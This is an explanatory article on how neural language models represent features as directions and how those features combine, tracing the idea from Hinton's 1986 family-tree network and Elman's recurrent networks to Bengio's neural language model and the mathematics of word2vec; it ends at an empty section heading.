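# How neural language models learn distributed features and how those features combine

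## Features, layers and the two senses of "distributed"

A neural language model predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. It is a large network of simple arithmetic units, and training on text sets the strengths of the connections between them. Inside the network, each piece of text becomes a long list of numbers. After training, these numbers encode properties of the text, such as that a noun is plural or that a sentence is about tennis. Researchers call these properties features. A distributed representation is a code that spreads each item over many units and uses each unit for many items.

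### From text to numbers

The pieces of text are tokens, which are words or parts of words. Jurafsky and Martin (2026) show in *Speech and Language Processing* that English tokens mostly match words, while a German title of 12 words can break into 27 tokens. In another of their examples, a model receives "So long and thanks for" and assigns a probability to each possible next token: 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the", 0.15 to "your" and 0.08 to "that". To write text, the program picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the end and runs the model again.

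The network computes with vectors. A vector is an ordered list of numbers, which we can picture as an arrow in a space with one dimension for each number. We can compare two vectors x and v by their inner product, written ⟨x, v⟩, which is the sum of the products of their matching entries. It is zero when the arrows are at right angles and, for fixed lengths, largest when they point the same way.

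A basic layer consists of many units, or neurons. Each neuron takes the inner product of the input vector x with its own list of weights, adds a constant called a bias, and passes the sum through a nonlinear function f. A common choice of f is the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The layer computes f(Wx + b), where each row of W holds one neuron's weights and b holds the biases. Without f, several layers could compute no more than a single layer, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is also a weighted sum. A layer's activations are the numbers it computes for a given input.

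Weights and biases together are the model's parameters, and current models have anywhere from under a billion to many trillions of them. They start out random. During training the model processes real text, and at each position a loss measures how badly it predicted the next token. The usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave that token. If the text above continues with "all", the loss is 0.82; if it continues with "your", the loss is 1.90. Gradient descent uses calculus to find the slope of the loss with respect to each parameter, then moves each parameter a small step in the direction that reduces the loss. Repeating this over trillions of tokens makes the predictions good. No one specifies which properties the network should represent, but a model will be better at predicting "flowers" after a sentence about roses, dahlias and peonies if its numbers represent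 what those three have in common.

### The parts of a transformer

Most large language models are transformers, and the terms interpretability researchers use for their parts owe much to *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda et al., 2021). A transformer begins with an embedding, a table that gives each token in the vocabulary its own vector. The residual stream, a running vector for each token in the text, starts as that token's vector from the table. Every later layer reads from the stream through a matrix of weights and adds its result back. So at any depth, the stream is the initial vector plus the outputs of all the layers so far. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

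Layers come in pairs, an attention layer followed by a feed-forward layer (also called an MLP). An attention layer contains several attention heads, which move information between tokens. Each head computes how much the current token should draw on itself and on each earlier token. It then averages vectors derived from those tokens, using these amounts as weights, and adds a transformed version of the average to the current token's stream. In "Ada lost her keys", a head at "her" could bring over information that the network holds at "Ada". The feed-forward layer processes each token separately. It typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, applies its nonlinearity to each neuron, and projects the result back down. GPT-3, a large model from 2020, stacks 96 such pairs.

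After the last layer, the unembedding takes the inner product of the final vector with a vector for each token in the vocabulary. This gives each token a score, called a logit. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each result by the sum of the results.

Elhage and colleagues pointed out that rotating the residual stream, along with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, would leave the model's behavior unchanged. The individual numbers in the stream therefore have no special meaning, and anyone looking for meaning has to look at directions. Feed-forward neurons are different because the nonlinearity acts on each one separately, which makes a single neuron more likely to represent something.

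### Features as directions

There is no agreed definition of a feature. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three in *Toy Models of Superposition*. The first counts any function of the input, which makes "cat plus car" as much a feature as "cat", although it looks like a mixture of features. The second counts only properties that people can interpret, which excludes a chemical structure that a protein model has detected but chemists have not. The third, which they preferred, counts properties to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron, though they admitted that this definition is slightly circular. In *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, Wattenberg and Viégas (2024) instead describe a feature as a unit of data that is useful for later computation, which includes intermediate results and upcoming outputs. In what follows, a feature is a property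 of the input that a network represents, usually as a direction in its activations, whether or not any human language has a name for it.

The words "usually as a direction" lean on the linear representation hypothesis. It states that an activation vector x is approximately a weighted sum of feature directions:

x = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₘvₘ = Σ aᵢvᵢ

Here vᵢ is the unit vector for feature i, and aᵢ is the strength of that feature on the current input, which is zero for most features. In the best-known example, from word embeddings, the vector for "king" minus "man" plus "woman" is close to the vector for "queen". Only the step from features to activations is linear, and working out whether a sentence is about tennis may take many nonlinear steps.

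To read feature j back out, take the inner product of x with its direction:

⟨x, vⱼ⟩ = aⱼ + Σ aᵢ⟨vᵢ, vⱼ⟩, summing over all i other than j

If the directions are at right angles, the sum on the right is zero and the reading is exact. If they overlap a little, the sum is an error called interference. For example, if "royal" is present at strength 1, "female" is absent, and their directions have an inner product of 0.1, the reading for "female" is 0.1 instead of 0. A neuron in the next layer computes this kind of weighted sum, so it can read a linearly stored feature in a single step. This is a large part of why Elhage and colleagues expected networks to learn linear codes.

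A model can use different vectors to write a feature and to read it. In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) distinguish the claim that activations are sums of feature directions from the claim that weighted sums of the activations can recover the features. In one of their examples, the directions for "cat" and "happy" overlap, but both features can be read perfectly because the vector that reads "cat" is at right angles to the direction that writes "happy", and vice versa. Overlap between two stored directions is therefore not enough to show that the features interfere with each other.

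How far this holds for real models depends on the strength of the claim. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a strong version, in which all features are linear directions, from a weak one, in which some are. The strong version faces counterexamples, such as days of the week that lie on a circle. The weak version is hard to refute because any counterexample can be excluded from the "some". The survey therefore recommends that every claim name a model, a layer, a feature and a dataset. The choice of feature made a large difference in an experiment on a network trained on moves in the board game Othello. Linear readouts of whether a square held a black or a white piece were right only 62–75% of the time, but accuracy reached 99% for whether the piece belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent. The survey adds that a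 successful readout shows only that the information is present. To show that the model uses it, one has to change the activation and see whether the output changes to match.

The circles may be less of a problem for the hypothesis than they seem. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), the interpretability researcher Chris Olah argued that the important part of the hypothesis is that features combine by addition and grow stronger by scaling. Neither property requires a feature to be one-dimensional, so a circle of weekdays could count as a single feature that occupies a plane.

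Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) proved in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* that, under certain conditions, the choice of directions is not arbitrary, even though a vector can be written as a sum in many ways. Suppose each input uses at most K features, the directions are sufficiently distinct, and every combination of K features occurs at varied enough strengths. Then no other list of directions describes the same activations with fewer features per input, and any shorter list must use at least twice as many features for some inputs. Their example is a person who always sees a tree beside a sidewalk and coins the word "sidewalktree" for the pair. If that person later sees a tree alone, they need two words to describe it, "sidewalktree" and "nosidewalk".

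Whether real activations meet these conditions is an empirical question. Peng and colleagues trained lists of directions, varying the list length, on two models that turn whole texts into vectors. About 70% of the features in lists of roughly 4,000 had a match in every larger list, up to 131,072. We would expect this if the activations really contain many of these features. But about 30% lacked a match in at least one larger list, and the experiment did not test whether the models use these features in their computations.

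### Three ways to store a coloured shape

The classic account of distributed codes is *Distributed Representations* (1986), by Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart. In a distributed code, each entity is a pattern over many units and each unit helps to represent many entities, whereas a local code uses one unit for each entity. They argued that distributed codes make generalization automatic. If a network learns that chimpanzees like onions, the change in its weights also affects its output about gorillas, because the patterns for the two animals share units.

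Spratling (2005), in *Local versus distributed*, called "local" and "distributed" a poor taxonomy of neural codes. Olah (2023), in a note also titled *Distributed Representations*, argued more specifically that "distributed" covers two different strategies with different strengths. To show this, he reworked examples that the neuroscientist Simon Thorpe had published in 1989.

Four colours and four shapes make 16 coloured shapes. If units that are either on or off represent these shapes, what could a unit in the next layer pick out, given that it can only form a weighted sum and fire when the sum passes a threshold?

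The local code has 16 units, one for each coloured shape. Using so many units lets a later unit select any set of items. For example, a later unit can fire only for black circles and white triangles by putting a weight of 1 on those two units and 0 on the rest. It can also detect "red" by putting weight on the units for all four red items. Olah warns against concluding from this that the code has a red feature, and the same caution applies to readouts in general.

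Thorpe's "semi-local" code has eight units, four for colour and four for shape. A single unit represents green, and a later unit can detect a green square with a weight of 1 from each of the green and square units and a threshold between 1 and 2. What a later unit learns about green carries over to every green shape. But that later unit can no longer select black circles and white triangles while ignoring black triangles and white circles. To select the first pair, the weights for black + circle and white + triangle must each exceed the threshold, so the four weights must add up to more than twice the threshold. To ignore the second pair, the same four weights must add up to no more than twice the threshold. Hinton and colleagues had made the same argument about points in a plane. The code also fails when two objects appear at once, since it does not record which colour goes with which shape.

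The dense code needs only four units, because four on/off units have 16 patterns, enough to give each coloured shape its own. A later unit can still select any single item by giving positive weights to the units that are on in that item's pattern and negative weights to those that are off. But if the patterns are arbitrary, it generally cannot select all items of one colour or shape, because no part of the pattern means "green".

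There are 65,536 possible sets of 16 items, and one can count how many of them a single later unit is able to select:

| Code | Units | What the units stand for | Sets a later unit can select |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local | 16 | One coloured shape each | 65,536 |
| Semi-local | 8 | One colour or one shape each | 6,902 |
| Dense | 4 | Nothing by themselves | 1,882 |

### Composition and superposition

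The eight-unit and four-unit codes save units in different ways, so Olah thinks it is a mistake to read the table as a scale from local to more and more distributed. The eight-unit code uses composition, representing an item by independent features that are active together. The four-unit code again treats every coloured shape as a separate feature, but uses superposition to store all 16 features in four dimensions by letting them overlap.

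Composition and superposition compete for the same capacity. A layer of m on/off units has 2ᵐ patterns. If n features can each be present or absent in any combination, they need 2ⁿ distinguishable patterns, so n can be at most m. If the features never combine, each needs only one pattern, so the layer can hold up to 2ᵐ of them, although reading them out requires a nonlinearity. Twenty units could hold 20 freely combining features, or 1,048,576 features that only appear alone. Writers sometimes credit distributed representations both with generalizing to new cases and with holding more features than neurons. On Olah's account, the generalization comes from composition and the extra room from superposition, and more of one tends to mean less of the other.

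The tension eases when features combine only a little. Suppose two of the four units encode colour and the other two encode shape, with each pair using one of its four on/off patterns for each value. The four units then represent eight features, and a later unit can read any of them with a weighted sum. This works because exactly one colour and one shape are present at a time, so only 16 of the 256 conceivable combinations of eight features occur. Thorpe's "semi-distributed" code similarly has colours overlap on one group of units and shapes on another. Units D and E together mean square, and units A and B together mean green, so the direction A + B has a clear meaning even though unit A alone does not.

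Features of language are probably sparse in this sense, since each sentence is about very few of the things a sentence could be about. If k out of d features are active, specifying which ones takes on the order of k log₂(d/k) bits, according to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026). For 10 active features out of 10,000, that is about 100 bits, compared with 10,000 bits if every combination were possible. Hinton and colleagues found a similar condition in 1986 for units that each respond to a broad zone of space. Broad, overlapping zones locate a single point more accurately than narrow ones, but the advantage disappears once many points fall in the same zone.

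Counting bits is only a rough guide to a real layer's capacity, because the activations are continuous and the next layer has to read them with little computation. Garg and colleagues showed that if every feature must be read out as a weighted sum with a small error, a layer can store m features, with at most k active at once, in a number of dimensions proportional to k² log m. They also proved that this number cannot be reduced much. Squaring the number of stored features therefore doubles the required width, while doubling the number active at once roughly quadruples it.

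## The 1986 family-tree network and the first neural language models

Thorpe designed the codes for his coloured shapes by hand. In many early demonstrations that distributed codes generalize, the experimenter also chose the codes, giving similar patterns to concepts that ought to be similar. Hinton (1986), in *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts*, trained a network that learned its own patterns. It had 576 connections and answered questions about the relatives of 24 invented people.

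### Two theories of concepts

Hinton wanted to join two theories of what a concept is. The first holds that a concept is a set of features, so Colin might be English, male and young. This theory explains why some concepts resemble each other and how a network can recover a whole concept from part of it, but it explains little about structured facts, such as who is whose aunt. The second holds that a concept is defined by its relations to other concepts. Colin would be defined as James's son, Charlotte's brother and Jennifer's nephew, with no need for inner features.

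The obvious network for the relational theory has one unit for each concept and one connection for each relation. Hinton, Srivastava and Swersky later gave two reasons why it fails in the lecture slides *Learning to predict the next word*. Connections carry no labels, so nothing distinguishes an "aunt" connection from a "mother" connection. A connection also joins only two units, but "A is between B and C" involves three things. They concluded that the two theories can be compatible, since a network can use features to implement the relations.

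Hinton split a fact such as (Colin, has-aunt, Jennifer) into three roles: person 1, relationship and person 2. Each role has its own group of units, and the pattern of activity in a group encodes the features of the person or relationship in that role. Knowledge about relationships then takes the form of rules about features. In one of his examples, a unit switches on when person 1 is old and the relationship holds between people of the same age, such as has-husband, since spouses in these families are the same age. That unit then switches on "old" in the group for person 2. Hinton called such a step a micro-inference.

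A micro-inference helps with many facts and extends to new people. If the network learns enough about Jane to represent her as old, it will predict that her husband is old too. But this works only if Jane's pattern contains the units that the micro-inference depends on, and a random pattern would not contain them. A drawback of the scheme is that Jennifer has one pattern as person 1 and a different one as person 2. In 1981, Hinton had proposed a way to translate between the two patterns, but he did not pursue it here.

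### From Colin to his aunts and back

The 24 people belong to an English family and an Italian family whose trees have the same shape. The network's bottom layer has one unit for each person and one for each of 12 relationships: father, mother, husband, wife, son, daughter, uncle, aunt, brother, sister, nephew and niece. Only one person unit and one relationship unit are on at a time, so the input contains no information about what any two people have in common.

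The person units connect to a group of 6 units, and the relationship units connect to another group of 6. Both groups connect to a central layer of 12 units. That layer connects to a layer of 6, which connects to 24 output units, one for each possible person 2. Each unit above the input turns its total input x into y = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), an S-shaped function that runs from 0 to 1.

For the question (Colin, has-aunt, ?), Colin's input unit is set to 1 and the other 23 to 0, so only his unit sends a signal to the group above. The six weights on its connections work like his row in a table, and this layer is an early version of the embedding layer in a modern language model. The relationship has-aunt also has its own six weights.

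The central layer then combines the two patterns. In the example from the slides, a person of generation 3 and a relationship that leads one generation up imply an answer from generation 2. Colin is English and an aunt is female, which leaves Margaret, Victoria and Jennifer. Victoria is Colin's mother, so the weights also have to exclude her. The trained network turns on the output units for Margaret and Jennifer, the two correct answers.

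Before training, the weights are random numbers between −0.3 and 0.3, so the network's answers are useless. The network learns by back-propagation, the method that Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986) presented in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*. The error is half the sum of the squared differences between the actual and desired outputs. Back-propagation works backward from the output to find the slopes of this error, which gradient descent needs.

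Suppose Jennifer's output unit is at 0.3. Hinton treated anything above 0.8 as fully on, so the unit is 0.5 too low. The slope of the S-shaped function at this point is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, which gives an error signal of −0.5 × 0.21 = −0.105 for the unit's total input. The minus sign means that more input would reduce the error. Now take a unit in the layer below, with an activation of 0.6 and a weight of 2 to Jennifer's unit:

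- The slope for the weight is the signal times the activation, −0.105 × 0.6 = −0.063, so gradient descent will increase the weight.
- The slope for the lower unit's activation is the signal times the weight, −0.105 × 2 = −0.21. Adding up this quantity over all 24 output units shows how the error depends on the lower unit.

The lower unit now has its own error signal, and the same calculation can continue down through the central layer to the two groups of 6 units. The slope for each of the lowest weights is multiplied by the activation of an input unit, which is 1 for Colin and has-aunt and 0 for all the others. Within the person and relationship tables, training on this fact therefore changes only Colin's row and has-aunt's row. It also changes the weights higher up, which every other fact uses. If questions about two people have similar answers, giving those people similar rows lets the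 same upper weights work for both.

The two trees contain 104 facts if Colin's two aunts together count as one answer. Later papers that count each aunt and uncle separately get 112. Hinton trained the network on 100 of the 104 facts for 1,500 sweeps. In each sweep, he added up the slopes over all 100 facts before changing any weight. After each change he also shrank every weight by 0.2%, a technique called weight decay, so that only weights that kept reducing the error stayed large. He added the decay to make the weights easier to interpret. Without it, 573 sweeps were enough to make the error negligible.

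### What the units encoded

When Hinton examined the weights from the 24 people to their group of 6 units, he could tell what several of the units represented. One separated the English from the Italians. Another encoded which of the three generations a person belonged to, with an intermediate activation for the middle one, although the training data didn't mention generations or how many there were. A third encoded which branch of the family a person came from.

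Most of the units ignored nationality, so each English person had almost the same pattern as the Italian in the same position. This is composition in Olah's sense, because nationality is one feature, others make up position in the tree, and whatever the upper layers learn about a position applies to both families. Because of this sharing, the network also slightly activated the corresponding person in the wrong family on every held-out question.

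None of the six units for person 1 encoded sex, even though the network has to tell aunts from uncles. Hinton argued that all 12 relationship words already fix the sex of person 2, so knowing the sex of person 1 doesn't help predict the answer. One of the six relationship units was devoted entirely to predicting the sex of the answer. Hinton expected more pressure to encode the sex of person 1 if the list had included "spouse". What a network represents depends on its task, so it can leave out a property that is obvious to us if that property doesn't improve its predictions.

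### Four held-out facts

Hinton ran the procedure twice from different random weights and tested the network on the four facts he had left out. It got all four right in one run and three in the other. An answer counted as right if the correct output was above 0.5 and all the others were below 0.5. Rumelhart and colleagues mention only the perfect score in their paper.

Simple correlations between inputs and outputs could not have produced these answers. If (Colin, has-aunt) is missing from training, Colin's unit has been on with other answers but never with "Margaret and Jennifer", so the correlations favor the wrong answers. To answer correctly, the network has to use features that Colin shares with other people.

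Lampinen, Hsu and McClelland (2017), in *Analogies Emerge from Learning Dynamics in Neural Networks*, showed why the nonlinearity matters for this kind of sharing, using a smaller task with two parallel sets of letters that shared no inputs or outputs. A purely linear network learned the parallel early in training but had to lose it to reach its best solution, while a network with a ReLU on its outputs could keep it. In about three quarters of runs, the ReLU network computed the same pattern for both sets and pushed the outputs for the wrong set below zero, where the ReLU set them to zero.

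Four test questions are enough to rule out guessing, since someone picking at random from 24 people would get three or more right about once in 3,600 attempts. But they are too few to estimate accurately how often the network would be right on unseen facts in general. A network that could answer only half of them would still get at least three out of four right 31% of the time. The test was also easy, because the network had already trained on 96% of the facts.

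Later work gives stronger support for the structure the network learned than for its test score. Lampinen and colleagues trained a simplified family-tree network from 100 different starting points, giving each family its own relationship inputs so that the families had even less in common. All 100 networks developed shared structure between the families, far more than chance would explain. The shape of the trees allows the families to be matched either directly or by flipping one tree left to right and swapping the sexes, and the networks used both.

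A 2026 re-implementation, cybertronai's *Family trees / kinship task*, averaged 1.9 correct out of 4 held-out facts over 10 runs, only 6 of which learned the whole training set. That average is far better than chance but worse than Hinton's results, even though an answer counted as correct if the single highest output was right. The re-implementation used a different tree, different nonlinearities and loss, and no weight decay, so it is not a strict replication. In the run it describes in detail, three of the six person units separated the nationalities, so Hinton's single nationality unit may be partly due to his training recipe or to luck.

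### Word classes from prediction

Hinton's network answered questions of a fixed size, but sentences vary in length, and a word's meaning depends on what came before it. Elman (1990), in *Finding Structure in Time*, handled this with a recurrent network. At each step, its hidden layer, the layer between input and output, receives the current word and a copy of its own activations from the previous step. The network's task was to predict the next word, so the text itself provided the correct outputs and nobody had to write out questions and answers.

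Elman generated 10,000 sentences of two or three words, such as "woman smash plate", from a vocabulary of 29. As in the family-tree network, each word had its own input unit, so the inputs did not mark any word as a noun or a verb. After six passes through the text, the network's predictions closely matched the true probabilities of the possible next words. Elman then recorded the 150 hidden activations each time a word appeared, averaged them for each vocabulary word, and grouped the words by similarity. The main division was between nouns and verbs. Verbs split according to whether they take an object, and nouns split into animate and inanimate, with further groups for humans, animals, food and breakable things.

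The researcher Tony Plate pointed out to Elman a problem with the averaging. The hidden activations depend heavily on the preceding words, and words of the same class tend to follow the same kinds of words. The averages for words of the same class could therefore be similar even in a network that had learned nothing. Elman responded by grouping all roughly 27,000 individual activations, and reported the same tree, with every occurrence of a word on that word's own branch. Running the same analysis on an untrained network would have measured the size of the effect directly.

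The same caution applies to his best-known test. He replaced "man" with a new word, "zog", and ran the sentences through the trained network without further learning. The average hidden-layer pattern for "zog" occupied the same position as the one for "man" had. The network had never trained on the input for "zog", so the result shows how strongly context shapes the hidden layer.

In *Distributed Representations, Simple Recurrent Networks, and Grammatical Structure*, Elman (1991) turned from the classes of words to their roles in a sentence. "Window" is always a noun, but it is the subject only in some sentences. The new sentences contained relative clauses, as in "boys who Mary chases feed cats", where the verb "feed" has to be plural to agree with "boys", even though the clause between them has a singular subject and verb. The network correctly predicted a plural verb in that position.

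To find out how, Elman looked for the directions along which the 70 hidden activations varied most. The second of these directions encoded whether the main subject was singular or plural. For "boy who boys chase" and "boys who boys chase", the activations differed along this direction throughout the relative clause and converged once the main verb appeared. So by 1991 Elman was already reading a feature from a direction across many units. The activations for relative clauses followed the same pattern as those for the main clause, but in a shifted region of the space, with a further shift for each level of embedding.

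The representation in Elman's network degraded after about three levels of embedding. The network also failed when Elman trained it on the full mixture of sentences from the start, and succeeded only when he began with simple sentences and added complex ones in stages. Servan-Schreiber, Cleeremans and McClelland (1988), however, found in *Learning Sequential Structure in Simple Recurrent Networks* that the same design could learn to perfectly recognize strings from a small grammar, and that its hidden patterns recorded the path taken through the grammar.

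### Relations as matrices

The family-tree network generalized poorly when many facts were missing. Paccanaro and Hinton (2001), in *Learning Distributed Representations of Relational Data using Linear Relational Embedding*, gave the features a simpler way to interact. They represented each person as a vector and each relationship as a matrix that maps one person's vector to approximately another's. If a is the vector for Colin and R is the matrix for "father", then Ra should be close to the vector for James.

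It is not enough to make the distance between Ra and the correct vector b as small as possible, because training can achieve this by shrinking everything to zero. Paccanaro and Hinton therefore made the correct person closer than the others. They maximized

P(b | Ra) = exp(−‖Ra − b‖²) / Σᵢ exp(−‖Ra − vᵢ‖²)

where the sum runs over the vectors vᵢ for all the people. This is a softmax in which closeness serves as the score. During training they gradually reduced the weight of the denominator, until the remaining goal was simply for Ra to equal b.

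When 28 of the 112 facts were left out of training, the method could generally complete all 112. In a second task, the objects were numbers and the relations were operations such as "+3" and "−2". After training on 143 of 430 facts, the method completed all 430. These tests are much harder than Hinton's four questions, but they are easier for this method than they look because addition and family relations have a regular structure that suits linear maps. Paccanaro and Hinton left open how well the method would scale to larger problems.

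Choosing the nearest person also gives only one of Colin's two aunts, and it names someone even when the tree has no correct answer, such as the father of a person at the top. Paccanaro and Hinton added a probabilistic model with a "don't know" option to handle both cases.

### Predicting real text

Until the 2000s, the standard language models were n-gram models. They count how often each word follows the previous one or two words, and fall back on shorter sequences when a longer one is rare. They cannot use much context because there are too many possible sequences. A vocabulary of 100,000 words allows 10⁵⁰ sequences of ten words. The counts also don't capture similarity between words, so training on "The cat is walking in the bedroom" does little to raise the probability of "A dog was running in a room".

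Bengio, Ducharme and colleagues (2003), in *A Neural Probabilistic Language Model*, used learned features to solve both problems, and credited the idea of learning distributed representations for symbols to Hinton and Elman. Their model looks up a vector for each of the previous few words and joins these vectors end to end into one long vector x. The scores for all possible next words are

y = b + Wx + U tanh(d + Hx)

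and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The matrix H and the biases d feed a hidden layer, whose nonlinearity tanh is an S-shaped function running from −1 to 1. U connects the hidden layer to the scores, b holds a bias for each word, and W is an optional direct connection from the word vectors to the scores. Training adjusts the word vectors along with everything else. Unlike Hinton's people, a word has the same vector in every input position.

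If "cat" and "dog" have similar vectors, the smooth function above gives them similar predictions. One training sentence then raises the probability of all the sentences made by swapping in similar words. The vectors had only 30 to 100 dimensions, for vocabularies of about 17,000 words.

Bengio and colleagues measured performance by perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per word. A perplexity of 100 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as someone choosing evenly among 100 words. On the Brown corpus, a collection of English texts with about 1.2 million words, they obtained these results:

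| Model | Previous words used | Test perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Best n-gram without word classes | 3 or 4 | 321 |
| Best n-gram with 500 word classes | 2 | 312 |
| Neural model without a hidden layer | 4 | 310 |
| Neural model with 50 hidden units | 4 | 268 |
| Neural model with 100 hidden units, averaged with a trigram model | 4 | 252 |

The best n-gram model had a perplexity 24% higher than the best neural model's. Part of the neural model's gain came from averaging its predictions with those of a trigram model (an n-gram model that uses the two previous words), which tended to make different mistakes. On 14 million words of news text the gap was smaller, with a perplexity of 117 for the n-gram model and 109 for the neural model. Training the neural model on that text took about three weeks on 40 processors.

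The third row of the table is the most relevant to how features combine. Without a hidden layer, each previous word's features can only add to the scores separately, and the model did about as well as the n-gram with word classes. Adding 50 hidden units, which respond to combinations of features from different words, cut the perplexity from 310 to 268. The longer context also helped the neural model, but it gave the n-gram models almost no improvement.

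Hinton could name what individual units encoded, but he had only four test questions. Bengio and colleagues tested their model on hundreds of thousands of words but left the interpretation of the learned vectors to future work. *Revisiting Simple Neural Probabilistic Language Models* reports that a scaled-up version of their design on modern hardware performs much better than expected and beats a baseline transformer when the context is short.

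Bengio and colleagues recognized a limitation of giving every word a single vector: "bank" has the same vector whether the text is about rivers or money. Elman's hidden layer did not have this problem, because its activations changed with the preceding words, and neither does the residual stream of a transformer. Bengio and colleagues also tried replacing the learned vectors with fixed ones calculated from how often words appear near each other. That attempt failed, although word2vec and other later methods obtained useful word vectors from little more than this kind of information.

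## How word co-occurrence becomes directions and shapes

Researchers at Google released word2vec in 2013. Its vectors can complete analogies such as "man is to woman as king is to queen", although it was not trained to do this. Word2vec is simple enough that researchers have since worked out mathematically where such regularities come from. The same reasoning explains why the months of the year form a circle, both in word vectors and in a transformer.

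### Real and fake neighbors

In *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (2013), Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues removed the hidden layer from Bengio's design, which made training fast enough for billions of words. One version of their network averages the vectors of the surrounding words to predict the word in the middle. The other, skip-gram, uses one word to predict the words within a few positions of it. For example, in "the queen wore a golden crown", the vector for "queen" should help predict "wore" and "crown".

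Computing a softmax over the whole vocabulary for every prediction would be slow. Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues (2013), in *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality*, therefore trained the network to tell real pairs of neighbors from fake ones. Each word has a vector w for when it is the central word and another vector c for when it is a neighbor. For each real pair, such as (queen, crown), the program draws k random words to make fake pairs, such as (queen, gravel). It estimates the probability that a pair is real as σ(⟨w, c⟩), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) is the S-shaped function from Hinton's network. Training maximizes

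log σ(⟨w, c⟩) + Σ log σ(−⟨w, c′⟩)

where the sum runs over the k fake neighbors c′. Each step increases the inner product for the real pair and decreases it for the fake ones. "King" and "queen" can become similar without ever appearing together, because training moves both of them toward the neighbor vectors for "crown" and "throne".

### Pointwise mutual information

Levy and Goldberg (2014), in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*, worked out which inner products this training aims for. Let P(w, c) be the share of all neighbor pairs in the text that consist of w and c, and let P(w) and P(c) be the shares for each word on its own. Since the program makes k fake pairs for every real one, the pair (w, c) turns up as a real pair in proportion to P(w, c) and as a fake one in proportion to k P(w)P(c). The best estimate of the odds that it is real is the ratio of these two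 numbers. An output of σ(x) corresponds to odds of eˣ, so the ideal inner product is the logarithm of that ratio:

⟨w, c⟩ = log [P(w, c) / (P(w)P(c))] − log k

The first term on the right is the pointwise mutual information, or PMI, of the two words. It compares how often they appear together with how often they would do so by chance. Suppose "queen" and "crown" each make up one in a thousand words, so they would make up one in a million pairs by chance. If they actually make up eight in a million, their PMI is log 8 = 2.08. With k = 5, the ideal inner product is 2.08 − 1.61 = 0.47.

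This formula also explains why adding two word vectors often gives a sensible result. The inner products are logarithms of ratios, so adding vectors multiplies the ratios, and only words that often appear near both inputs score highly. In the phrase vectors that Mikolov and colleagues trained, "Vietnam" plus "capital" was closest to "Hanoi", and "Czech" plus "currency" was closest to "koruna".

We can arrange the ideal inner products in a matrix with a row for each word and a column for each neighbor. Word2vec factorizes this matrix, which means it approximates the matrix by the product of two much smaller ones, one holding the word vectors and the other the neighbor vectors. Levy and Goldberg's Wikipedia vocabulary had 189,533 words, so the full matrix has about 36 billion entries, while two sets of 500-dimensional vectors contain only about 190 million numbers.

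With so few numbers, the vectors cannot match every entry. Levy and Goldberg's formula is exact only when there are enough dimensions to set each inner product independently. It does not specify which approximation word2vec finds when there are fewer, and the choice of approximation affects how well the vectors perform. Levy and Goldberg also computed vectors directly, by finding the closest low-dimensional match to a version of the matrix with its negative entries set to zero. With k = 1 and 100 or 500 dimensions, these vectors came closer to the optimum of word2vec's own objective than word2vec did, but word2vec was still better at analogies.

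### The largest modes come first

Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, found out which approximation gradient descent reaches by solving a slightly simpler problem. They gave each word a single vector for both roles, approximated the loss by a formula that is quadratic in the inner products, and weighted the pairs so that errors on all of them count equally. The ideal inner product for words i and j is then

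Mᵢⱼ = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / ½(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ)

This is close to the PMI for pairs that appear together about as often as they would by chance, but it is always between −2 and 2. For "queen" and "crown" above, it is 1.56 instead of 2.08. For two words that never appear together, it is −2, while their PMI is minus infinity.

A symmetric matrix like M is a sum of simple patterns, called eigenmodes:

Mᵢⱼ = Σ λₖ vₖ(i) vₖ(j)

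Each eigenvector vₖ assigns one number to every word, and its eigenvalue λₖ measures how much that pattern contributes to the matrix. The best d-dimensional word vectors use the d eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues, provided these eigenvalues are positive. Word i has the coordinate √λₖ vₖ(i) along direction k, so the inner product of two word vectors sums the contributions of those d eigenvectors. The directions are therefore a property of the text, and one can calculate them without training a network. For 10,000 words, building and factorizing the matrix took about 10 minutes on one ordinary graphics card.

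In vectors trained on Wikipedia, the words closest to the first direction were names such as "jones", "scott" and "gary", which are common in biographies. The second direction was about government and the third about geography. By the hundredth direction, the closest words no longer had an obvious theme.

Karkada and colleagues also derived the order in which the modes appear. If the vectors start out very small, each mode grows along its own S-shaped curve, and mode k takes off after a time of roughly

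τₖ = (1/λₖ) ln(λₖ/s²)

where s² is the mode's initial size. With s² = 0.001, a mode with eigenvalue 10 takes 0.92 units of time, and one with eigenvalue 5 takes 1.70. The network therefore learns broad topics before fine distinctions, and it adds roughly one dimension at a time. The formula is exact when the vectors start out aligned with the modes. For random starting vectors, Karkada and colleagues gave a derivation that they expect, but have not shown, can be made rigorous. In their experiments the formula predicted the learning curves well even with ordinary starting values, although the modes in word2vec itself mixed a little.

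They then compared several kinds of 200-dimensional vectors for the same 10,000 words:

| Method | Analogies correct | Agreement with human ratings of word similarity (MEN test) |
|---|---|---|
| Word2vec | 68.0% | 0.744 |
| Training with the approximate loss | 65.1% | 0.755 |
| Direct factorization of M | 66.3% | 0.755 |
| Direct factorization of PMI, negative entries set to zero | 50.6% | 0.740 |
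| Direct factorization of PMI | 8.4% | 0.448 |

The plain PMI matrix does badly because pairs of words that rarely appear together have huge negative entries, and a least-squares fit uses most of its capacity to match them. M's success is good evidence that the simplified problem captures most of what word2vec learns.

### Why king, queen, man and woman form a parallelogram

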